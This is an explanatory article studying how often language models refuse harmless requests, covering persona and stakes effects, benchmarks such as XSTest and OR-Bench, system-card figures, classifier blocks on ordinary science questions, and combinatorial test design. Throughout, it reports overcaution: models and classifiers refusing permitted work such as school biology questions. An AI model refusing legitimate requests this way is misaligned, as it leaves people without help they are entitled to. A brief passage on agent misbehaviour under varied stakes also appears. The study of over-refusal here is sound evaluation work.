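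Campbell and colleagues conclude from the comparison that the models respond to a request's similarity in meaning to harmful content, rather than to keywords. They also found that refused requests cluster together. Refusals made up 32.7% of the ten nearest neighbors of refused requests, compared with 12.3% for answered requests.

But embeddings also reflect topic, sentence form and every word outside the list of 11, so their success doesn't rule out an effect of vocabulary. The synonym experiment showed that replacing a single word in a harmless prompt can noticeably lower refusals, and many such words would not appear on a list of attack terms. A fairer test would compare the embeddings with a classifier that uses all the words in each request.

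### Biographies and personas

Li and colleagues also varied the user's age, gender, ethnicity and favorite American football team. GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information more often when the user was young, female or Asian-American. Refusal rates also differed between fans of different teams, and the model tended to treat fans of teams with conservative supporters more like conservative users. ChatGPT wrote the user biographies. Two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on requests for restricted information, so some of the demographic differences may come from details of individual biographies.

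*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) uses a tighter design that changes one sentence about the user. It tests models on AgentHarm, a set of harmful multi-step tasks for AI agents with harmless counterparts. Each model received the task alone, then with a short biography of a project coordinator who reads, watches movies and travels, and then with the same biography plus "I have a mental health condition." The table gives refusal rates on the harmless tasks.

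| Model | No biography | Ordinary biography | With the added sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

Opus 4.5 refused 94.3% of the harmful tasks without a biography and 95.5% with the full biography. Almost all of its additional refusals were of harmless tasks. GPT-5.2 had more room to improve on harmful tasks, and the full biography raised its refusal rate on them from 48.9% to 59.1%.

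Nothing in the ordinary biography suggests danger, so its effect is hard to explain. It might come from the content or from having unrelated text before the task. Adding the health sentence had a modest further effect, which for many models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a smaller follow-up with three models, sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect.

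Researchers also use "persona" for someone whose judgment the model should imitate. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to classify texts as, for example, a Muslim person or a woman would. They used 15 personas and nine wordings of the instruction. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, how polite a text was or how offensive it was.

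Fifteen personas and nine wordings give 135 versions of every text. Running them all would have been expensive, so the researchers used Monte Carlo sampling, randomly drawing ten versions of each text while keeping the personas and wordings balanced. This produced 30,000 to 50,000 prompts per task, which they gave to every model.

The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On average, the models refused 1.4% of prompts about logical relations between sentences, 5.6% of those about politeness and 14.7% of those about offensiveness. The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how much each feature multiplied the odds of refusal (refusals divided by answers). Compared with a reference persona, a Black persona multiplied the odds by about 14, a White persona by about 9 and a Muslim persona by about 4. A male persona hardly changed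 the odds.

Persona effects shrank in newer versions of two of the three model families, Llama and Qwen. On the offensiveness task, naming a persona raised refusals by 14 points in Llama 3 8B and 17 points in Qwen1.5-32B, while Llama 3.2 3B and the two Qwen2.5 models almost never refused, with or without a persona. In the Gemma family, the effect grew. The first Gemma models almost never refused, but naming a persona raised refusals by 13 points in Gemma 2 9B. More capable models therefore don't always show smaller persona effects, and the differences between families probably reflect their safety training.

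The regression gives each persona a single coefficient for all models and tasks, so it estimates only main effects. The raw rates suggest large interactions. With a Black persona, the Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models refused about 48% of prompts and Gemma 2 refused 9%, averaged over the politeness and offensiveness tasks. Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for transgender and non-binary personas. Wording had the smallest overall effect, yet on the offensiveness task Llama 3 8B refused 55% of prompts that allowed a free-form answer, compared with 23% across all answer formats. The random sample includes these combinations, so the same data could be used to estimate the interactions.

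Giving a model a persona can also reduce refusals. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, asked OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B to divide points between members of arbitrary groups, as in a classic psychology experiment on favoritism. The model often refused, but it did so much less often when assigned a one-sentence personality, whether that personality was agreeable or skeptical.

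The description of a third person can also affect refusals. *Hearsay* (2026) asked vision-language models for a diagnosis from a medical image that was not attached, and varied the patient's demographic description. Refusing was the right response in every case, but refusals depended on the description in six of nine combinations of model and image type. The association was strongest for Claude with skin images, at 0.92 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A test set that describes every patient the same way would miss this dependence.

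### Evidence on stakes

Very few experiments vary the stakes while holding the request fixed. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) came close with 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Each set applies the same task to an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen. Across 18 models, the refusal rates were 20.0%, 33.6% and 41.8%, respectively.

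Refusals clearly rose with the hazard, but changing the target also changes what the user asks for and how the request is worded. Weidener and colleagues checked that no technical keyword occurred at only one hazard level, but a published example from the highest level includes the words "toxin" and "select agent", the US term for a regulated pathogen or toxin. The experiment cannot separate a reaction to such words from a judgment about possible damage.

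The effect of the hazard also depended on the task. When the user wanted to design a protein that binds to the target, the four Claude models' refusals rose from about 34% for a human protein to 100% at the middle hazard level. When the user wanted a script to analyze data, refusals rose only from 27% to 35%. These figures come from Anthropic's API and may reflect separate filters as well as the models' own training.

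Other studies vary factors related to stakes. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) sorts 300 requests on ten topics into five levels of harm, but each level contains different requests. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) keeps the request more constant by asking models to set up the same experiment on another AI system, with either a clear safety purpose or a vague remark that the work might help future research. Claude and Kimi responded to the difference, but the study varied the experiment's benefit rather than the damage it could do.

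A cleaner test would keep the request word for word and change only a sentence about the setting. For example, an administrator could ask for the same command to delete old user accounts on a practice machine or on a hospital's live system. It would also help to cross the stakes with other features, because the effect of the stakes may change direction depending on those features. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) measured misbehavior by an AI agent rather than refusal. Lower stakes reduced misbehavior by 11 points when the agent received strong feedback from its environment, but increased it by 18 points when the feedback was moderate.

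## How often do current models refuse harmless requests?

Current models rarely refuse harmless requests on the oldest public tests. In August 2026, six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but 6% to 33% of the prompts in a harder set. Two months earlier, the classifiers around Claude Fable 5 were blocking almost every biology question. The rates differ so much mainly because the tests contain different requests.

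### The design of XSTest and OR-Bench

Röttger and colleagues wrote XSTest's 250 harmless prompts by hand, 25 for each of ten types that resemble harmful requests in different ways. Some prompts use a figure of speech or a word with a second, innocent meaning ("execute a plan"). Others involve harmless targets, video games or historical events, and one type asks for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. The researchers then made small edits to these prompts to create 200 harmful ones, so that a model could not do well by answering everything. There are fewer harmful prompts because each one in the discrimination and privacy types corresponds to two harmless ones.

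XSTest varies the reason a prompt is harmless and keeps most other features fixed. Every prompt is a single English sentence phrased as a question, and the design doesn't systematically vary the persona or the stakes. Bianchi and colleagues found that refusal training on questions carried over only partly to commands, so a model that scores well on XSTest may not do as well on commands.

Refusal rates varied widely between the labeled types. In 2023, GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 harmless prompts (6.4%), and 13 of those 16 asked for private details of fictional characters. It refused 52% of that type and none of seven other types. Llama 2, running with its original system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts. Its rate was 96% for prompts with a harmless setting, such as a game, and 12% for figures of speech.

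Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated prompt writing in *OR-Bench* to test over-refusal on a much larger scale. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy. They removed duplicates, then had Mixtral rewrite each remaining prompt as five that should be harmless but might still trigger a refusal. Three other models judged the rewritten prompts, and the researchers kept those that a majority considered safe. Because the judges sometimes overreacted to keywords, the researchers also had an unmoderated model answer the flagged prompts and restored a prompt if the judges found the answer safe. This produced about 80,000 harmless prompts.

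OR-Bench varies the topic, but its instructions to the rewriting model narrowed the phrasing. They ruled out words such as "legal" and "safe" and fictional framing, which the model had overused in early attempts. The set should therefore contain few prompts like "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?", the type that Llama 2 refused most often in XSTest. Cui and colleagues did not cross the ten categories with personas, stakes or sentence forms.

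OR-Bench also includes a toxic set of 600 harmful prompts and the hard subset of about 1,300 harmless prompts that Zhang and colleagues used for their synonym test. The hard subset contains prompts that several of the largest or newest models of the time had refused, so it is good for comparing models but can't show how often ordinary users get refused.

Choosing prompts that models refuse also raises the share of prompts that are mislabeled. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to 1.8% of the prompts that pass their judges are actually harmful. In a set of 80,000, that would be up to about 1,400 prompts, more than the whole hard subset. Models are especially likely to refuse these harmful prompts, so some of the refusals that count as errors on the hard subset may be correct.

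### Results from August 2026

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six models 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets, once each. Two judge models from other companies labeled every reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both labeled it one. The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused in its own words, excluding blocks by company classifiers. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts that look unsafe.

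| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench hard subset (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 71.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 94.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 82.2% |

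XSTest is close to saturated. The models refused between one and seven of 250 prompts, so the scores barely separate them. Refusal rates on OKTest and CoCoNot were also low, at 1.7% or less. Models have probably improved, but developers have also had three years to train on prompts of this type, and perhaps on XSTest itself. Models may refuse less familiar kinds of harmless requests more often.

The models still differ on the harder sets. Haiku 4.5 refused about five times as many prompts from OR-Bench's hard subset as Opus 5 did. The models that refused more of HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless prompts. Cui and colleagues found the same pattern in 32 earlier models, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusals of the toxic set and refusals of the hard subset.

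Opus 5 refuses more often in use than the table shows, because the table leaves out requests blocked by Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers stopped 17.4% of the hard subset before or during the reply, nearly three quarters of the 23.6% refused in total. They also stopped 34.6% of HarmBench. The other five models had few or no such blocks.

Measured refusal rates depend on the counting method too. Jordan also searched all the replies for stock refusal phrases, as Cui and colleagues did to score their full set of 80,000 prompts. By that method, GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of the 7,664 prompts and Opus 5 refused 7.0%. According to the judges, the rates were 20.9% and 11.5%. The phrase search greatly exaggerates the difference between the two models because GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 tends to decline conversationally.

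### Over-refusal in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic also runs private tests and reports the results in its system cards. The harmless prompts are on sensitive subjects but are appropriate to answer. They cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and each is a single message. Anthropic tests models through the API without a system prompt, and again with the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer app. In the September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives these over-refusal rates:

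| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% |

Small differences between models' refusal rates on this test mean little. In the July card for Opus 5, Anthropic gave Fable 5's rate on claude.ai as 0.49% rather than 0.59%, and it attributes such changes to routine updates of the test.

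Every model refused more harmless prompts on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API. These instructions also reduce under-refusal. On the matching set of harmful prompts, Fable 5.1's unsafe-response rate was 5.3% through the API and 0.5% on claude.ai. Fable 5.1 was the only model with no over-refusals through the API, and its unsafe-response rate there was the highest of the recent Claude models in the card. Anthropic grades this test strictly and counts as unsafe some answers that discourage drug use but include procedural detail.

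The tests vary topic and language, but Anthropic reports the main result as one average. It gives separate rates for a few areas, such as child safety, but none by difficulty, phrasing or persona, so errors concentrated in one kind of prompt are hard to see. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused 1.54% of harmless prompts, up from 0.99% for its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic attributes the increase mostly to prompts about explosives, where the model was sometimes too cautious about topics such as safety procedures and regulation.

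The June card for Sonnet 5 doesn't give a refusal rate for explosives. If the 16 areas had equally many prompts and every refusal was about explosives, the rate for explosives would be 16 × 1.54%, or about 25%, which is the upper limit. The real rate is presumably lower, since some refusals occurred in other areas, but the average is consistent with Sonnet 5 refusing one in five harmless questions about explosives.

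Anthropic ran all of these tests without its production classifiers. Fable 5's rate of 0.01% therefore describes the trained model alone, and people who used Fable 5 in June had a very different experience.

### The classifiers around Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it stated that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the same announcement as reporting no fallback to the weaker model in more than 95% of sessions. The 5% figure counts sessions rather than requests and includes sessions in which the classifier was right to trigger, so it is not an over-refusal rate.

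Independent evaluators triggered the classifiers more often because their tests include more science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* collects their results. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, recorded a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, had refusals on about 35% of its tasks. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

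Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once using the weaker model's answers in place of refusals and once counting every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference comes from refused questions that the weaker model answered correctly, so the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

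*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* reports a small experiment in which the blocks depended sharply on topic. The experiment covered 120 multiple-choice questions, 15 from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked on Fable 5 |
| --- | --- |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 of 45 |
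| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The samples are tiny, and 15 blocks out of 15 would be quite possible even if the true block rate were about 80%, but the difference from mathematics is too large to be chance.

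The result for computer security probably differs from the near-total refusals Vals AI found on cybersecurity because the two tests asked for different things. An exam question about security concepts gives an attacker little help, while a practical task may involve finding or exploiting a weakness. If so, the block rate depended on the combination of topic and task, and a single figure for "cybersecurity" would be misleading.

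Many of these blocks were deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A virologist who asks an innocent question within the classifier's intended scope gets no answer from Fable 5, but Anthropic doesn't count that block as a false positive, so the false-positive rate can be low while over-refusal is high.

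Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since launch. At the end of June it added a cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In August it retrained the biology classifier, and it reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model. Fable 5.1, released in September, keeps the same biology safeguards. It lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code and blocks defensive security work less often than Fable 5 did, though still more often than Opus 5. The June figures are therefore out of date for everyday biology, but requests in some professional fields are still largely blocked.

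### Low averages and bad cells

An overall over-refusal rate is a weighted average of the rates in the individual cells:

$$R = \sum_c w_c \, r_c$$

Here $r_c$ is the share of harmless requests in cell $c$ that the system refuses, and $w_c$ is that cell's share of the harmless requests in the test. A cell where the system refuses every harmless request adds only 1 percentage point to the average if it contains 1% of those requests.

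The MMLU experiment gave each subject equal weight, and its overall block rate was 36%. If 98% of the questions had come from mathematics, philosophy and econometrics and 2% from high-school biology, the overall rate would have been 2%, with the same rates in every subject. Similarly, Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions could be true even if nearly every biology question were blocked, provided that few sessions involve biology.

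Larger test sets don't solve this problem if they leave cells empty. Half of the 600 cells in the earlier example are harmless. XSTest has 250 prompts, too few to put one in each of those 300 cells. OR-Bench has 80,000 but could still miss many of the cells because nobody assigned its prompts to personas or stakes.

Tests that vary several features at once need at least one prompt per cell, but one prompt is weak evidence about any single cell. If a model refuses half of the requests in a cell, a single randomly chosen prompt will miss the problem half the time. With five prompts, the chance of missing it falls to about 3%.

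## How does combinatorial testing choose which combinations to cover?

Combinatorial testing is a way of choosing a small set of tests that still contains every pair, or every triple, of feature values. The set can be small because each test covers many combinations at once. For example, a request with a topic, a phrasing, a persona, a level of stakes and an intent covers ten pairs of values.

Combinatorial testing grew out of design of experiments, the branch of statistics that plans which combinations of conditions to try. Katragadda, Cody and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage*, trace its basic tool, the covering array, to that field. Richard Kuhn, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recalls in a LogiGear magazine interview, *D. Richard Kuhn*, that he and Dolores Wallace were investigating software failures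 in medical devices when a colleague, Raghu Kacker, showed him Bell Labs work on experimental design and testing. The idea was that some failures occur only when components interact.

### How many conditions a software failure needs

NIST studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two parameters (inputs or settings) cause most software failures, and that progressively fewer failures need three or more acting together, according to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*.

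In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo compiled evidence on how many conditions must combine to trigger a software failure. Among 109 medical device recalls, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws, and no flaw needed more than four conditions. In an early web browser and an early web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. They also analyzed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system, where a single value was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, two values together were enough for 93%, and three were enough for 98%.

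These figures describe failures that somebody noticed and reported. The 109 recalls came from a set of 342, and the other reports lacked the detail needed to count the conditions. People are also less likely to notice a failure that needs five unusual conditions. In the NIST guide *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) warn that testing pairs alone may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and recommend covering combinations of four to six values where failures would be serious.

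### Covering every pair and every triple

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define the t-way coverage of a dataset $D$ as

$$CC_t(D) = \frac{|D^t|}{|U^t|}$$

Here $D^t$ is the set of combinations of $t$ feature values that appear in the data, and $U^t$ is the set of all valid combinations of $t$ feature values. Two-way coverage is the share of valid pairs of feature values that appear in the data. A covering array is a set of tests with 100% coverage for a chosen $t$, and testers want it to be as small as possible.

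Covering arrays can be much smaller than the full set of combinations. Ten on-off settings have 1,024 combinations, but *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an array that covers every pair in six tests, and the NIST guide has one that covers every triple in 13. For $n$ features with $v$ values each, the number of tests needed to cover every combination of $t$ features grows roughly as $v^t \log n$. Adding values to each feature therefore increases the number of tests much faster than adding features does.

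For a safety dataset, suppose a developer distinguishes 10 topics, 6 phrasings, 5 personas, 3 levels of stakes and 2 intents. That makes 10 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 1,800 cells. The number of pairs is much smaller:

$$60 + 50 + 30 + 20 + 30 + 18 + 12 + 15 + 10 + 6 = 251$$

The first term counts the pairs of a topic and a phrasing, the second those of a topic and a persona, and so on. The developer needs at least 60 requests, because there are 60 pairs of a topic and a phrasing and each request contains only one of them. Dividing the total number of pairs by the ten in each request gives a weaker lower bound of 26. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to take the $t$ features with the most values and multiply their numbers of values together.

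Sixty requests are also enough. The developer can number the topics 0 to 9 and the phrasings 0 to 5, then write one request for each combination of topic and phrasing. The sum of the two numbers determines the other features. Its remainder when divided by 5 gives the persona, its remainder when divided by 3 gives the stakes, and an even sum makes the request harmful. If chemistry is topic 3 and a blunt command is phrasing 1, the sum is 4, so the request is harmful and has persona 4 and stakes level 1. Each topic gets six consecutive sums and each phrasing gets ten, which is enough to reach every persona, every level of stakes and both intents. The sums run from 0 to 14, and each gives a different one of the 15 pairs of persona and stakes. The 60 requests cover all 251 pairs while filling only 3% of the cells.

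There are 1,126 triples. Topic, phrasing and persona alone have 300 combinations, so covering every triple takes at least 300 requests. The developer can reach that minimum with the same trick by writing one request for each of the 300 combinations and adding the persona's number to the sum before choosing the stakes and the intent.

Random selection is less efficient. Sixty requests drawn uniformly at random from the 1,800 cells would cover about 81% of the pairs on average, and covering the rest would take many more draws. For ten features with four values each, the NIST guide reports that 151 planned tests cover every triple, while random selection needs more than 900.

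Some combinations make no sense, and the formula leaves them out of $U^t$. For example, a request to hurt a named person "without getting caught" has no harmless version. Excluding these combinations makes the smallest array much harder to find, as Serra and colleagues explain, although heuristic methods usually find a good one.

### Why intent has to be one of the features

If intent is left out, the example has 203 pairs, and 60 harmful requests could cover them all, giving the dataset 100% coverage with no harmless requests. That dataset could reveal under-refusal but not over-refusal. The same is true of any test set with only harmful requests, such as those the test generator ASTRAL produces.

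Even with intent as a fifth feature, coverage can look high despite this gap. The 60 harmful requests cover 227 of the 251 pairs of values, or 90%. The NIST guide also describes a stricter measure, which counts a pair of features only when every combination of their values appears. By that measure, coverage is 60%, because all four pairs of features that include intent are incomplete. A developer who reports a coverage figure for safety data should therefore list the missing pairs of values that involve intent.

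Two-way coverage that includes intent guarantees that each topic, phrasing, persona and level of stakes appears in both harmful and harmless requests. That is enough to expose a single feature value that triggers refusal, at least if the model reacts to it consistently, but it may not expose a trigger that requires two values together. Suppose a model answers harmless requests that contain either a security term or a claim of authorization, but refuses those that contain both. A two-way array will include a harmless request with the term, a harmless request with the claim, and a request with both, but the request with both may be harmful, in which case refusing it is correct. Only three-way coverage guarantees a harmless request with both.

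The same gap affects training. In the 60-request array, half of the requests on each topic and half of those with each phrasing are harmful, so neither feature alone predicts intent. But each pair of a topic and a phrasing occurs only once, so it appears with only one intent. For example, the array's only blunt chemistry command is harmful. A model could therefore label all 60 requests correctly from topic and phrasing without learning anything about harm.

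The 300-request array includes both intents for every pair of features, but only one intent for each combination of topic, phrasing and persona. In general, including both intents for every trigger of $m$ features requires covering combinations of $m + 1$ features. For triggers of up to four features, the developer would have to fill all 1,800 cells.

### Coverage and balance

Coverage measures whether a combination appears, not how often. In the earlier example of 1,000 training requests, one word appears in 90 of the 100 harmful requests and 9 of the 900 harmless ones. All four combinations of word and intent occur, so two-way coverage is 100%, yet 91% of the requests with the word are harmful.

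The table shows how the word's predictive value changes with the size of the two small groups. Every row has full coverage, 90 harmful requests with the word, and 891 harmless requests without it.

| Harmless requests with the word | Harmful requests without it | Share harmful, with the word | Share harmful, without the word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 99% | 1.1% |
| 9 (original data) | 10 | 91% | 1.1% |
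| 90 | 10 | 50% | 1.1% |
| 8,019 | 10 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 283 | 283 | 24% | 24% |

If the data had no harmless requests with the word, adding one would fill the empty cell but barely change what the word predicts. Adding 81 harmless requests with the word to the original data would bring its predictive value to 50%. The word would still strongly predict intent, because a request with it would be 45 times as likely to be harmful as one without it. To make the word independent of intent by adding only harmless requests that contain it, the developer would need 8,010 of them.

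Adding to both small groups takes 547 new requests instead of 8,010. With 274 more harmless requests that contain the word and 273 more harmful requests that don't, the word and the intent become practically independent. However, harmful requests in plain wording are the hardest kind to collect. Complete independence may not be necessary, since alarming words are some evidence of harm in real requests too.

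A covering array includes each pair of values at least once, and an orthogonal array also includes all the pairs from the same two features equally often. The 60-request array is not orthogonal, because some pairs of persona and stakes occur once and others six times. For equal frequencies, the number of requests must be divisible by the number of possible pairs for every two features, such as 60 for topic and phrasing, 50 for topic and persona, and 18 for phrasing and stakes. The smallest number that meets all these conditions is 900.

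| Requirement in the five-feature example | Smallest number of requests |
| --- | --- |
| Every pair at least once | 60 |
| Every triple at least once | 300 |
| Every pair equally often | 900 |
| Every triple equally often | 1,800 |

Balancing the triples therefore means filling every cell. Software testers can usually manage with the smaller arrays because one test can reveal a fault that always occurs under the same conditions. Training is different because a model learns from how often things occur together.

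### Coverage of machine-learning data

Researchers have applied these measures to data for other kinds of models. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, introduced a measure for comparing two datasets, which later papers call set-difference coverage:

$$1 - \frac{|A^t \cap B^t|}{|B^t|}$$

Here $A^t$ and $B^t$ are the combinations of $t$ values in datasets $A$ and $B$, so the result is the share of $B$'s combinations that $A$ lacks. If $A$ is the training data and $B$ is the test data, 0 means the training data contains every combination in the test data, and 1 means it contains none of them.

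Cody and colleagues tried the measure on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four features: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, the amount of ink, and the image's position on a map that a second neural network had learned. An image counted as covered if all six pairs of its feature values occurred in the training data.

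| Rotation | Accuracy | Training pairs missing from test data | Test pairs missing from training data | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% | 31% | 10% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% | 24% | 9% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% | 21% | 9% |

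The network did worse on uncovered images at every angle, so missing pairs helped identify difficult test cases. But accuracy on covered images also fell, from 96% to 21%, and at 90 degrees most of the errors were on covered images. The four features missed much of what made rotated digits difficult. The share of new pairs in the test data hardly changed as accuracy fell. The share of training pairs missing from the test data rose steadily, but in early experiments the correlation disappeared when the researchers left out the map feature.

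Another experiment compared two training sets. The first had 9,000 images rotated by 15 degrees, and the second had 12,000 images, with 4,000 each at 0, 15 and 30 degrees. On 30,000 test images rotated by 30, 45 or 60 degrees, the model trained on the first set was right about 73% of the time, and the model trained on the second about 85%. The number of uncovered test images fell from 1,337 to 232. But the second training set was also larger and included one of the tested angles, 30 degrees. The test used all 10,000 images available at each angle, so it apparently included some of the second model's training images. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from better coverage.

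In a third experiment, the researchers retrained the upright model for steep angles. Training only on uncovered images did not improve its accuracy, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone. It worked better to mix in images from the wider regions of the map where uncovered images occurred. A developer who fills the gaps in refusal data with a few odd examples could run into the same problem.

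Results on other data are mixed. In *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error*, Cody and Freeman (2023) studied six small datasets, including ones on wine, rice and breast cancer, and found that how well coverage anticipates errors depends heavily on the dataset. Transforming the features to better separate the classes made coverage better at anticipating errors in 10 of 18 comparisons, but worse in all three for rice. Katragadda and colleagues used missing combinations to choose which examples people should label next. Their best method, which also used the model's uncertainty, came first in six trials, one fewer than the best standard method.

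Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a combination that appears only once in the training data may not influence a model, so they measure how often each combination occurs and how uneven the counts are. In a pilot study with one public dataset and several classical learning algorithms, uneven counts sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard measures of a feature's importance did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it. If refusal data behave similarly, equal counts for every combination are not necessarily best, and developers will have to retrain models to test the effect.

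### The dispute over coverage metrics

Some of the earliest work on combinatorial testing of neural networks measured coverage inside the network instead of in the data. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes one tool, DeepCT, which tracks combinations of neurons and generates inputs to reach combinations that earlier tests missed.

In 2019, Li, Ma, Xu and Cao criticized this approach in *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading*. They argued that most possible combinations correspond to adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network, and few to natural ones. A tester who pursues full coverage would then spend most of the effort on inputs that rarely occur. In initial experiments with natural inputs, they also found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of inputs the network misclassified.

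Cody and colleagues replied that set-difference coverage avoids the first problem because it compares two sets of natural data instead of counting every possible combination. They presented their MNIST results as a refutation of the second claim. Those results show that one coverage measure can track errors on natural images, although the correlation depended on the choice of features. But this measure uses features of the data, while the critics had tested coverage of neurons. The reply makes a reasonable case for measuring coverage in data, but it leaves the objection to neuron coverage largely unanswered.

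The first criticism also applies to refusal data. Many of the 1,800 cells will contain requests that almost nobody sends, but a covering array gives those cells the same priority as cells containing common requests.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

For ordinary software, Qin and colleagues found that t-way coverage was a valid predictor of how many faults a set of tests detects. They compared 295,624 sets in 32 scenarios from eight open-source projects. The NIST guide gives an example of such a fault, in which a program fails whenever the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Any test that meets both conditions will reveal it.

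A language model's errors are usually inconsistent. It may refuse only some of the requests in a cell, or refuse the same request on only some attempts, so testing each combination once is only a minimum.

The feature values are also much less precise than those in software testing. When software has a continuous input, testers divide it into ranges and assume that one value stands for its whole range. That assumption is reasonable for a pressure below 10, but much less so for "a blunt chemistry question from a student", which could take thousands of forms. Zhang and colleagues found that a trigger word's effect also depends on the prompt around it, so a model that answers one request in a cell may still refuse another.

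Combinatorial testing also assumes that interactions between only a few features trigger most failures, as *TestifAI* (2026) notes. NIST had evidence of this for software. In *M³-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested this directly for vision-language models. They distorted images in five ways, such as blurring, and questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors, each at four strengths, which gives 400 joint distortions. They ran all of them on 1,500 questions with four open models, so they knew where every failure was and could calculate how many a smaller test plan would have found.

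Many failures appeared only when both inputs changed. Two Qwen models failed under at least one joint distortion on 29% and 26%, respectively, of the questions they answered correctly under all 40 single distortions, even though fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed. With random sampling turned off, about 90% of the failures occurred again when the researchers reran the tests.

The researchers then compared ways of choosing 25 joint tests, the smallest number that covers every pair of values. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

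| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% |
| Distortions that most often caused failures in three other models | 80% | 80% |

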